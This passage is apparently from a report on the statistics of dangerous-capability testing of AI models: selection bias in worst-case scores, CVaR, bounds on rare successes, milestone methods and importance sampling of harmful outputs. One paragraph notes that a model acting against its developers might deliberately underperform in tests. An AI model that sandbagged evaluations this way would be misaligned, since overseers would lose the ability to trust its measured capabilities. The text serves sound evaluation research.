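Suppose 100 tasks all have a true success probability of 5%, and testers make ten attempts at each. On any one task, the chance of no successes is 59.9%, of one success 31.5% and of two 7.5%. That leaves a chance of about 1.15% for three or more, which would be an observed success rate of at least 30%. Across 100 tasks, the chance that this happens at least once is:

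1 − (1 − 0.0115)^100 ≈ 69%

Testers who report only their worst task will therefore usually report a success rate at least six times too high. The error grows as they add tasks, even though all the tasks are equally dangerous.

| Number of tasks | Average of the highest observed rate | Chance that at least one task shows 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 11% |
| 100 | 28% | 69% |
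| 1,000 | 37% | above 99.9% |

*Ten attempts per task, when every task has a true success probability of 5%.*

The task with the highest score is likely to be one on which the model was lucky, so picking it out after seeing the results tends to overstate the model's ability. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

For two equally hard tasks, *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for the bias. If the two observed rates are independent and have roughly normal errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the higher one will on average exceed the true rate by:

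√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2π)

If both tasks have a true rate of 50% and testers make ten attempts at each, each score has a standard deviation of about 15.8 percentage points. The bias is about 8.9 points, so the higher of the two scores will average about 59%. Standard deviations shrink with the square root of the number of attempts, so quadrupling the attempts halves the bias. In the case with 100 tasks, raising the attempts per task from ten to 100 would lower the highest observed rate from an average of 28% to about 11%.

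The bias from picking the highest score is largest when the tasks are equally hard. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, if the random variation stays the same, real differences between the options can only reduce this bias. If one task is much easier for the model than the rest, it will usually score highest for that reason rather than by chance.

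The same bias arises when testers choose the best of several prompts or trained versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. A developer who entered both and published only the higher score would gain 17 points by chance.

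The remedy is to rerun the top task and estimate its success rate from the new attempts only. Ten new attempts would expose most false alarms, because a task with a true rate of 5% again has only a 1.15% chance of three or more successes. But ten are not enough, because a task with a true rate of 30% has a 38% chance of fewer than three successes, and testers might wrongly dismiss it. With 100 new attempts and a cutoff of 15 successes, the chance of mistaking a 5% task for a 30% task is below 0.1%, as is the chance of the reverse.

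Re-running several of the highest-scoring tasks is safer than re-running only the top one, because the model may have scored low by chance on the most dangerous task the first time. Fresh attempts give an unbiased estimate of the model's true score on whichever task the testers picked, but if they picked the wrong one, that estimate will on average be lower than the true maximum.

Luck affects how often a model appears to succeed, but the model in the example can do any task on which it succeeded even once, and an attacker with 100 attempts would probably manage it again. Marking errors are a greater threat than luck to the claim that a model "can" do something, because a single false success could become the reported worst case. Testers need to read the transcript of a top result as well as repeat the test.

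The maximum also ignores every other result. A model that solves one task 90% of the time has the same maximum as a model that solves 50 tasks 90% of the time, although the second gives attackers many more options. Conditional value at risk is a less extreme alternative that averages over the worst few per cent of tasks.

### Why the tested maximum may still be too low

Re-running the top task corrects for luck in the configurations that testers tried, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the others. Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests can therefore establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. New software, further training or a better prompt might turn a failure into a success, and a model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt.

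Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, this argument can be answered for misuse, because testers only need to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their worst result will be at least as bad as the attackers'. Testers can gain an advantage by removing the model's safeguards or retraining it, provided attackers can't do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and that current tests fall short of what is possible.

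This solution does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Such a model might deliberately do badly in a test, or use abilities that no human tester had drawn out. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but only where people have suitable examples to train on.

Publishing the weights removes much of the testers' advantage, because attackers then have the same model and can keep improving their methods for years after the test. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, which gave it a strong position in August 2025 but not necessarily for long. METR also notes that its review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result for others to build on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*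 lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour after such changes as an unsolved problem.

A reported maximum may be too high because of luck and too low because of limited effort, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. More attempts reduce the error from luck but not the error from limited effort.

### Using a lower bound

A lower bound can still support a decision if testers state how hard they tried and leave room for someone to do better. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, takes this approach. Developers who sign it agree to match the methods that relevant attackers could use to draw out a model's abilities, and to report to the EU's AI Office how they did so. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.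 Barnett and Thiergart likewise recommend setting red lines much more conservatively than would be necessary if tests were reliable, although they would not base decisions mainly on tests.

Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. Suppose a success rate of 50% would be dangerous, and better software might multiply the measured rate by 14, as Project Naptime's did. The alert level would then have to be about 3.5%. With ten attempts at a task, one success gives an observed rate of 10%, so nearly every test would trigger the alert. A wide margin is therefore practical only with many more attempts. For gpt-oss, by contrast, none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. That would justify a narrower margin if later methods were no better, but nobody could know at the time whether they would be.

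Stating how much effort went into a test lets readers judge the safety margin for themselves. Suppose a report says that a skilled team with $1 million of computing power and three months to retrain the model did not get above 10%. Readers can compare the team's resources with those of a lone novice or a government, and the result would be reassuring about the novice but much less so about the government. A report that says only "the model cannot do this" makes a claim about every possible attacker and gives readers no basis for that comparison.

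Developers do not always make that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy half marks on this point. In the policy, the developer acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities and calls for caution, but does not justify the claim that its own tests are thorough enough.

The margin also has to remain adequate for as long as the decision stands. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can test again when better methods appear, and restrict access if the results are worse. Tse and colleagues argue that developers who plan to publish a model's weights should set their alert levels lower from the start, because they will not be able to restrict access afterwards.

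## What does conditional value at risk add?

The average success rate falls whenever testers add tasks that the model can't do, while the maximum ignores every result except the highest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the mean of only the worst outcomes, those within a stated fraction such as the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, where the outcomes are losses. In a dangerous-capability test, a task's success probability or the amount of harm takes the place of the loss, and higher values are still worse.

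### Value at risk and the losses beyond it

CVaR builds on an older measure, value at risk (VaR). VaR at level α is the smallest number that at least a fraction α of outcomes do not exceed. If a bank's yearly VaR at 95% is $10 million, the bank has at least a 95% chance of losing no more than $10 million in a year. The bank's CVaR at 95% is its average loss in the worst 5% of years.

Suppose a model's success probability is 0 on 90 dangerous tasks, 0.2 on five and 0.8 on another five. The average is 0.05. VaR at 95% is 0.2, because exactly 95 tasks have a success probability of 0.2 or less. CVaR at 95% is the mean of the five highest probabilities, which is 0.8. CVaR at 90% is the mean of the ten highest, which is 0.5.

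VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the model became certain to succeed on its five best tasks, CVaR at 95% would rise from 0.8 to 1, but VaR would stay at 0.2. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, as the expected loss in those cases. It also notes that CVaR changes smoothly with the level, while VaR can jump. In the example, moving the level from 94% to 96% raises VaR from 0.2 to 0.8, but CVaR only from 0.7 to 0.8.

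Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate both measures at once. In the form now standard, the formula is:

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Here X is the outcome, E is the average over outcomes and b is a trial threshold. A small increase in b raises the first term and lowers the second. The second term falls by more than the first rises as long as more than a fraction 1 − α of outcomes lie above b, so the expression stops falling when b reaches VaR. At that point it equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst cases.

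With α = 95% and b = 0.2, five of the 100 tasks exceed the threshold by 0.6 each, so the average excess over all tasks is 0.03. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.6, and adding 0.2 gives 0.8. A threshold of 0 would give 1, so it is not the minimum.

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR. In the example, ten tasks have a success probability of at least 0.2, so the shortcut gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Acerbi and Tasche show that the shortcut works for continuous distributions but can give the wrong answer when several outcomes are tied at the threshold. Ties are common in capability tests because ten attempts per task allow only 11 possible success rates. Testers can avoid the error by sorting the tasks and averaging exactly the worst 5%. With 78 tasks, 5% is 3.9 tasks, so the three worst count in full and the fourth has a weight of 0.9.

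### Adding risks together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. They called measures that meet all four "coherent". For losses X and Y and a risk measure R, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if X is never greater than Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), so combining two risks never creates extra risk.
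- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.

VaR fails the second condition. Suppose two sites each have a 4% chance of an accident that costs $1 million, and the accidents are independent. VaR at 95% is zero for each site, because each has a 96% chance of no loss. But the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96^2, or 7.84%, so VaR for the two together is $1 million. A regulator who calculated VaR only for each site separately would miss this risk.

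CVaR at 95% is $0.8 million for each site, because accidents make up four percentage points of the worst 5% of outcomes. For both sites together, the worst 5% consists of a 0.16% chance of losing $2 million and a 4.84% chance of losing $1 million. The average loss in that 5% is $1.032 million, which is less than the $1.6 million from adding the two sites' CVaRs.

Acerbi and Tasche explain why this always holds. In the worst 5% of cases for the combined loss, the first site's loss can't average more than it does in that site's own worst 5%, and the same is true of the second site. CVaR therefore lets an assessor set separate limits for, say, the cyber and biological harm from one model, knowing that if both are met, CVaR for the total harm will not exceed the sum of those limits. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, said that VaR does not allow a firm to divide a risk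 limit among its activities and can discourage it from diversifying.

Subadditivity matters when assessors add up amounts of harm, but less so for a list of success probabilities, because the sum of two tasks' probabilities has no obvious meaning. For such a list, the stronger objection to VaR is that it does not measure how dangerous the tasks beyond the threshold are.

### From the mean to the maximum

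At level 0, CVaR averages every outcome and equals the mean. As the level rises, CVaR averages a smaller set of the worst outcomes, until only the maximum is left.

| Level | Tasks included in CVaR | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | Worst 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% | Worst 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | Worst 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% | Worst 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 99% | Worst 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

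*Success probability of 0 on 90 tasks, 0.2 on five and 0.8 on five.*

CVaR can distinguish between models that have the same maximum. A model with a success probability of 0.8 on one of 100 tasks and 0 on the rest has a maximum of 0.8, but its CVaR at 95% is 0.16.

CVaR still depends on which tasks the testers include. If they add 100 tasks that the model never completes, the worst 5% grows from five tasks to ten, and CVaR at 95% falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If they add 300 instead, it falls to 0.25, although the model is as dangerous as before. Testers can avoid this by averaging a fixed number of tasks, such as the five most dangerous, instead of a fixed percentage.

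Luck also inflates CVaR, though less than it inflates the maximum. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, each with a true success probability of 5%, the highest observed rate averages 28%. The mean of the five highest rates averages about 22%, which is still more than four times the true probability. Testers therefore need to make fresh attempts at the tasks in the tail, just as they would for a single worst task.

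### A trap with pass-or-fail results

For one pass-or-fail task, CVaR contains no information beyond the average. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the success probability. If p is less than 1 − α, the worst fraction of attempts contains every success and is otherwise made up of failures. If p is larger, it contains only successes. So:

CVaR = min(1, p/(1 − α))

At a level of 95%, a success probability of 2% gives a CVaR of 40%, which is 2% multiplied by 20. Any success probability of 5% or more gives 100%, so a task the model completes one time in 20 has the same CVaR as one it always completes.

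The same thing happens if testers pool all the attempts in a test. In the 100-task example, the average success rate is 5%, so CVaR at 95% over the pooled attempts is 100%. Testers have to estimate each task's success probability first and then average those probabilities over the most dangerous tasks. Pooling would also hide the difference between Systems A and B from the first section. CVaR at 90% would be 100% for both, instead of 100% for A and 10% for B.

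CVaR can also be informative for a single task if the harm comes in degrees. Suppose one model takes over one computer in every attempt, while another takes over 20 computers in 5% of attempts and none in the rest. Both average one computer per attempt, but CVaR at 95% is 1 for the first model and 20 for the second.

Even then, CVaR adds nothing to the mean when harm is rarer than the chosen tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves this for scores where low is bad. The equivalent result for harm scores, where high is bad, is that if fewer than 5% of runs cause any harm, CVaR at 95% is exactly 20 times the mean. Two models that both cause harm this rarely will therefore always rank the same way on both measures.

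One model might take over 25 computers in 4% of runs, while a second model takes over 100 computers in 1% of runs. Both have a mean of 1 and a CVaR at 95% of 20. At 99%, CVaR is 25 for the first and 100 for the second. To detect rare but very severe harm, an assessor needs a tail no wider than the share of runs that cause it, which requires many more runs.

Bourigault and colleagues encountered this limit while looking for ways to estimate CVaR with less computation. Their method restarts a system from chosen intermediate points instead of always running it from the beginning. It uses a small pilot to estimate how much each point contributes to the uncertainty in CVaR, then devotes more of the remaining computation to the points that contribute most. On a standard grid-navigation problem, its mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs using the same amount of computation.

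They also tested it on language models that answer a question and then review their own answer. The comparison was a version that chose restart points by their effect on the mean. The CVaR version was more accurate in 23 of 24 settings on exam questions with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes, but the mean-based version was more accurate in 15 of 16 on questions about financial reports. For the typical financial question, the two scores were identical, as they should be when errors make up a smaller share of answers than the tail does.

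### Repeated attempts and the choice of tail

Drawing several outcomes at random and keeping the highest also gives more weight to the tail. Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, used this kind of "stressed sampling" to judge investments. Sun and Yao (2017), in *On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR*, studied the version for losses, the expected maximum of k independent draws.

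All k draws fall within the lowest fraction u of outcomes with probability u^k. The chance that the maximum falls close to quantile u is therefore proportional to the derivative of u^k, which is k·u^(k−1). Writing Q(u) for the value at quantile u:

expected maximum = ∫ Q(u) k u^(k−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

The mean, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are all weighted averages of quantiles, known as distortion risk measures. They differ only in their weights.

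| Measure | Weight on quantile u |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere |
| VaR at level α | All on the quantile u = α |
| CVaR at level α | 0 below α, 1/(1 − α) above it |
| Expected maximum of k draws | k·u^(k−1) |

With k = 20, the expected maximum gives the worst outcome a weight of 20, the same as CVaR at 95%. But CVaR puts all its weight on the worst 5% of outcomes, while the expected maximum puts 64% there and the rest on less severe ones. Sun and Yao prove that the expected maximum is coherent and that it equals a weighted average of CVaRs across all levels. For k of at least two, the weight on level α is k(k − 1)(1 − α)α^(k−2).

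For a pass-or-fail task, the maximum of k attempts is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With p = 10% and k = 2, levels below 90% contribute 18 percentage points to Sun and Yao's mixture and levels above 90% contribute 1 percentage point. The total is 19%, which equals 1 − 0.9^2.

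Pass@k and CVaR are therefore closely related mathematically, but they have different uses. Pass@k models an actor who makes k attempts and needs one to succeed. Evidence about budgets, prices and detection can show that a chosen k is too high or too low. CVaR reflects the assessor's decision about which outcomes to weigh. An assessor may choose the worst 5% out of caution, and evidence about attackers can't show that 5% is wrong.

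In the 100-task example, the chance of success depends heavily on how someone chooses tasks. Someone who picks one task at random and attempts it 20 times has a 9.9% chance of at least one success. If they pick a new task at random for each of the 20 attempts, the chance is 64%. Someone who already knows which five tasks are the most dangerous has an 80% chance on the first attempt. CVaR at 95% is 0.8 in all three cases.

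CVaR matches the last person's chance of success, and it can serve as a model of an attacker who chooses tasks well. Sun and Yao write CVaR a second way, as the highest average achievable by reweighting the outcomes, with no weight above 1/(1 − α) times its normal value. At 95%, this describes an attacker who can favour some tasks but can make none more than 20 times as likely as in a random pick. An assessor who justifies the 95% level this way is making a claim about attackers and needs evidence for it.

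Assessors can also combine the two measures by computing pass@k for each task and then CVaR across tasks. With ten attempts per task, a success probability of 0.2 becomes a pass@10 of 89%, and 0.8 becomes almost 100%. The average pass@10 over all 100 tasks is 9.5%, while the CVaR, the mean over the ten most dangerous tasks, is 95%. The number of attempts represents how many tries the attacker gets, and the number of tasks included in the CVaR reflects the assessor's priorities.

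### How researchers have used CVaR on language models

Researchers have mostly applied CVaR to harmful outputs, such as biased or toxic text. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) compared 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with one response per prompt. Three language models rated each response for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, which rises steeply when any rating is close to its maximum, and calculated its mean and its CVaR at 95% for each model.

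| Model | Mean score | CVaR at 95% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

*Five of the 11 models that Abhishek and colleagues tested. Lower is safer.*

The two measures ranked the models identically, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped adjacent places, and their intervals overlap on both measures. Abhishek and colleagues give a different pair as an example of CVaR reversing a decision, but both models in that pair keep their ranks. None of the 11 models form a pair with similar averages and a more than twofold difference in the tail, although the paper reports that models can differ in this way. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest,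 while the highest CVaR is only about five times the lowest.

SHARP is therefore weak evidence that CVaR changes which model looks safest. It was more useful for identifying what the worst responses had in common. Bias contributed 44% of the tail score for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable information was the largest contributor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix first.

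The scores also depend on the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The first two were also among the 11 models compared, so they helped rate their own responses. Removing any one judge left the ranking similar or unchanged. Abhishek and colleagues caution that the scores are not probabilities of real harm, and that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer.

Other researchers have used CVaR to set limits on what a system may output. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the instructions that a developer adds to every user's query. The developer tests each candidate on a sample of queries, calculates an upper bound on the mean, VaR or CVaR of some unwanted quality in the responses, and keeps the candidates whose bound is below a limit. The developer can then choose the most helpful of those.

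In an example from Zollo and colleagues, a company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. This requirement is a limit on VaR, so it doesn't restrict how toxic the other 7.5% can be, whereas a limit on CVaR would.

Automatic toxicity scores often disagree with human ratings. To account for this, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, find a cutoff for the automatic score that keeps CVaR of the human ratings below a chosen limit. For each prompt in a calibration set, their method generates many responses, discards those above a trial cutoff, and records the worst human rating among the rest. It then calculates CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the highest cutoff that stays within the limit. In use, the system generates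 responses until one scores below the cutoff.

They tested this with 10,000 prompts and 40 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B, an old model from Meta, at CVaR levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. CVaR stayed within the limit on the remaining prompts, and their new method for calculating the margin needed fewer responses per prompt than two older ones. However, the experiment tested the statistics but not agreement with real people, because the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier and the automatic scores came from a deliberately biased version of it.

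The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration set. This assumption is a serious limitation for misuse, because an attacker looks for prompts that produce unusually harmful results. Zollo and colleagues make the same basic assumption, although they extend some of their bounds to cases where the prompts change.

CVaR can also guide training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to improve their worst responses to each prompt. Users can set how much of the tail counts. They might choose a wide tail for casual conversation, which makes CVaR close to the average, and a narrow one for medical advice.

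None of these studies measures whether a model can complete a dangerous task, and their methods are hard to apply to capability tests because the 5% means something different there. If a set of prompts resembles what users send, the worst 5% of prompts represents about 5% of use. But testers usually choose dangerous tasks to cover particular abilities, so 5% of the tasks does not correspond to 5% of attacks or of anything else outside the test.

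### How little data a 5% tail contains

SHARP's CVaR estimates are much less certain than its means because they use only the worst 5% of its 901 prompts, or about 45 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval for CVaR runs from 18% below the estimate to 21% above it, while the interval for the mean extends only about 7% either way. Abhishek and colleagues could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by CVaR.

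Tests of dangerous capabilities usually have fewer tasks. AISI's analysis of token budgets used 78 of its own cyber tasks, so the worst 5% is about four tasks. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 attack scenarios. With 20 tasks or fewer, the worst 5% is at most one task, so CVaR at 95% is the maximum.

Even with 100 tasks, the CVaR estimate depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example are a random sample from a much larger set with the same proportions, whose true CVaR at 95% is 0.8. About 26% of the time, the sample will contain three or fewer of the most dangerous tasks, and its CVaR will be 0.56 or less. On average, the estimate will be about 0.70, even if testers know the exact success probability of every sampled task. More attempts at the same 100 tasks would not correct this error, because the missing information is about tasks outside the test.

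## How can success too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. Its observed success rate is 0%, but its true success probability could be much higher. If that probability were 26%, the model would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a success probability of up to about 26% at 95% confidence.

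With n attempts and no successes, the upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives a limit of 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. After ten failures it gives 30%, slightly above the exact figure.

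These limits are much less reassuring if an attacker can retry. If p is 26%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. So after seeing ten failures, testers can't tell whether the model will never do the task or would almost certainly do it within 100 attempts. More generally, if testers see n failures and an attacker then makes k attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

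| Attacker's attempts, compared with the testers' | Highest pass@k compatible with no successes in testing |
|---|---|
| One three-hundredth as many | 1% |
| One tenth as many | 26% |
| The same number | 95% |
| Ten times as many | above 99.9% |

*Upper limits at 95% confidence, for independent attempts at one task.*

To show that pass@k is below 1%, testers need about 300 failed runs for every attempt the attacker could make. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means 300,000 failed runs, which would cost $3 million at $10 a run.

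Pooling failures from many tasks doesn't reduce the number of attempts each task needs. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the rule of three puts its average success rate below 0.3%. One of those tasks could still have a success probability of 26%, because the average would be only 0.26% if the other 99 had a probability of zero.

### Splitting a task into milestones

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to learn more from tasks that models almost never completed. They divided each task into milestones that an agent had to pass in order, and ran the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each one. Multiplying the milestone success rates gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

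If a task has two milestones, each with a 5% chance of success, the whole task has a 0.25% chance of success. In 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance that none succeeds, and only about five will reach the second milestone. With roughly the same effort, testers could run each milestone 100 times and see about five successes at each. Multiplying the two observed success rates then gives an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of one from complete runs.

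On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single try. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that what the same 40 failures imply about a series of tries depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

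If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 166 full tries. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, a failure uses up only one try at the current milestone, and the same bound covers just ten of these shorter tries.

The difference grows with more tries. If the success probability at each milestone were 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so 8.8% is about the highest probability consistent with the results. At that rate, an agent that always restarted would need about 11,500 complete tries for an even chance of finishing, while one that kept its progress would need 42 tries at single milestones. An intruder who can reuse a password from an earlier run is closer to the agent that keeps its progress.

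Both calculations assume that the agent has to follow the chosen route. Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested this by running ten harmless tasks 100 times each. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were close to the actual success rates. When they judged only the final result, the actual rate was above the method's 97.5% upper limit on seven of the ten tasks. On one task, the estimate was 39% and the actual rate was 79%.

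The models sometimes skipped a milestone, did the steps in a different order or found a solution nobody had planned for. Estimates based on milestones therefore tend to be too low, which makes a model look safer than it is. They work best when there is only one plausible route.

Phuong and colleagues used another method, called expert best-of-N, for milestones that the agent never passed. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the testers sort them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert then picks the first one that would help. Picking the i-th action adds log₂(i(i + 1)) "bits" to a running total of how much help the model needed. This is equivalent to giving the first action a probability of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions over all the steps gives an estimate of the probability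 of success on the task.

The method counts even a perfect first choice as only 1/2, so a model that needed no real help on a ten-step task would get an estimate of one in 1,024. On the simplest task that Højmark and colleagues used, repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time but the method estimated 0.4%. They concluded that neither milestones nor expert best-of-N was reliable enough for critical decisions.

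### Predicting pass@k from a few attempts

A model's results on other tasks can help testers interpret repeated failures on one task. If the model solves many of the other tasks only occasionally, the task with no successes may simply need more attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* uses this idea to forecast pass@k for k much larger than the number of attempts testers can make on each task.

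Earlier forecasts often relied on the power law of pass@k. Researchers estimated pass@k for small k, plotted it on logarithmic scales, and extended a straight line through the points to larger k. But the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less precise than others. The power law may also hold only for values of k larger than those tested. Some of these forecasts gave success rates above 100%.

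The newer method assumes that success probabilities across tasks follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. It chooses the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes across all tasks most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. If a task has no successes in 10 attempts, the method uses that count and does not assume that the task's success probability is zero.

The Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution from the earlier example has an average success rate of 10%. If a model has failed ten times at a task from this distribution, its chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is about 65%. Using the observed success rate would put that chance at 0%, while using the upper limit for the task on its own would put it as high as almost 100%.

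The method also chooses which task to attempt next. It picks the one with the fewest successes so far and, if several are tied, the one with the fewest attempts. The hardest tasks determine pass@k when k is large, so further attempts at easy ones add little information.

The researchers tested their forecasts on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each. They forecast from a small share of the attempts and compared the forecasts with the full results. Their forecasts were the most accurate across the models and data they tried, while those from an earlier Beta-based method were consistently too low for large k. They could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from choosing attempts adaptively, although adaptive selection clearly helped on simulated data with a few very hard tasks.

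A Beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast may be too high if some tasks are impossible. The method also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same success probability, so the forecast may be too low for attackers who change their prompts after a failure.

### Importance sampling

Some outcomes are so rare that even thousands of attempts produce few examples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful answers are this rare. They gave five small, openly downloadable models 313 harmful requests, without any wording to bypass safeguards, and generated 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

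| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*The single answer uses the most likely token at every step. The 10,000 answers use random sampling.*

Which model looked safer also depended on the number of answers per request. Below about 1,000, the 8B Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but above that it gave harmful answers to more requests.

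The judge's marking errors build up over 10,000 answers and could explain some of the increase. But the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if it makes mistakes equally often for every model, they can't account for most of the 74% it flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sampled answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrected for the modification. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) for the probability that the modified one does. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N sampled answers is:

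(1/N) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over the N answers

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the modified version does so 20% of the time. If each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the modified version, it counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. A sample of 500 answers from the modified version would contain about 100 harmful ones, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

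In practice, the weights differ from answer to answer. The estimate is right on average as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer the original can. But if the modified model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that is relatively common in the original, a small sample will probably miss it, making the estimate too low. The ideal modified model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the probability the testers want to know, and a single answer would be enough. Nobody can sample from that model directly, so Angell and colleagues searched for a close approximation.

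Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their method could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Estimates far below that are hard to check. Even at one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 direct samples will contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison.

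The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a provider. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. In a long agent run, the importance weight is a product of ratios from every step, so it can vary much more.

Importance sampling also showed that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the rewrites more effective. The probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Even a thorough estimate for one wording therefore doesn't establish the risk when many people phrase the same request differently.

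### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

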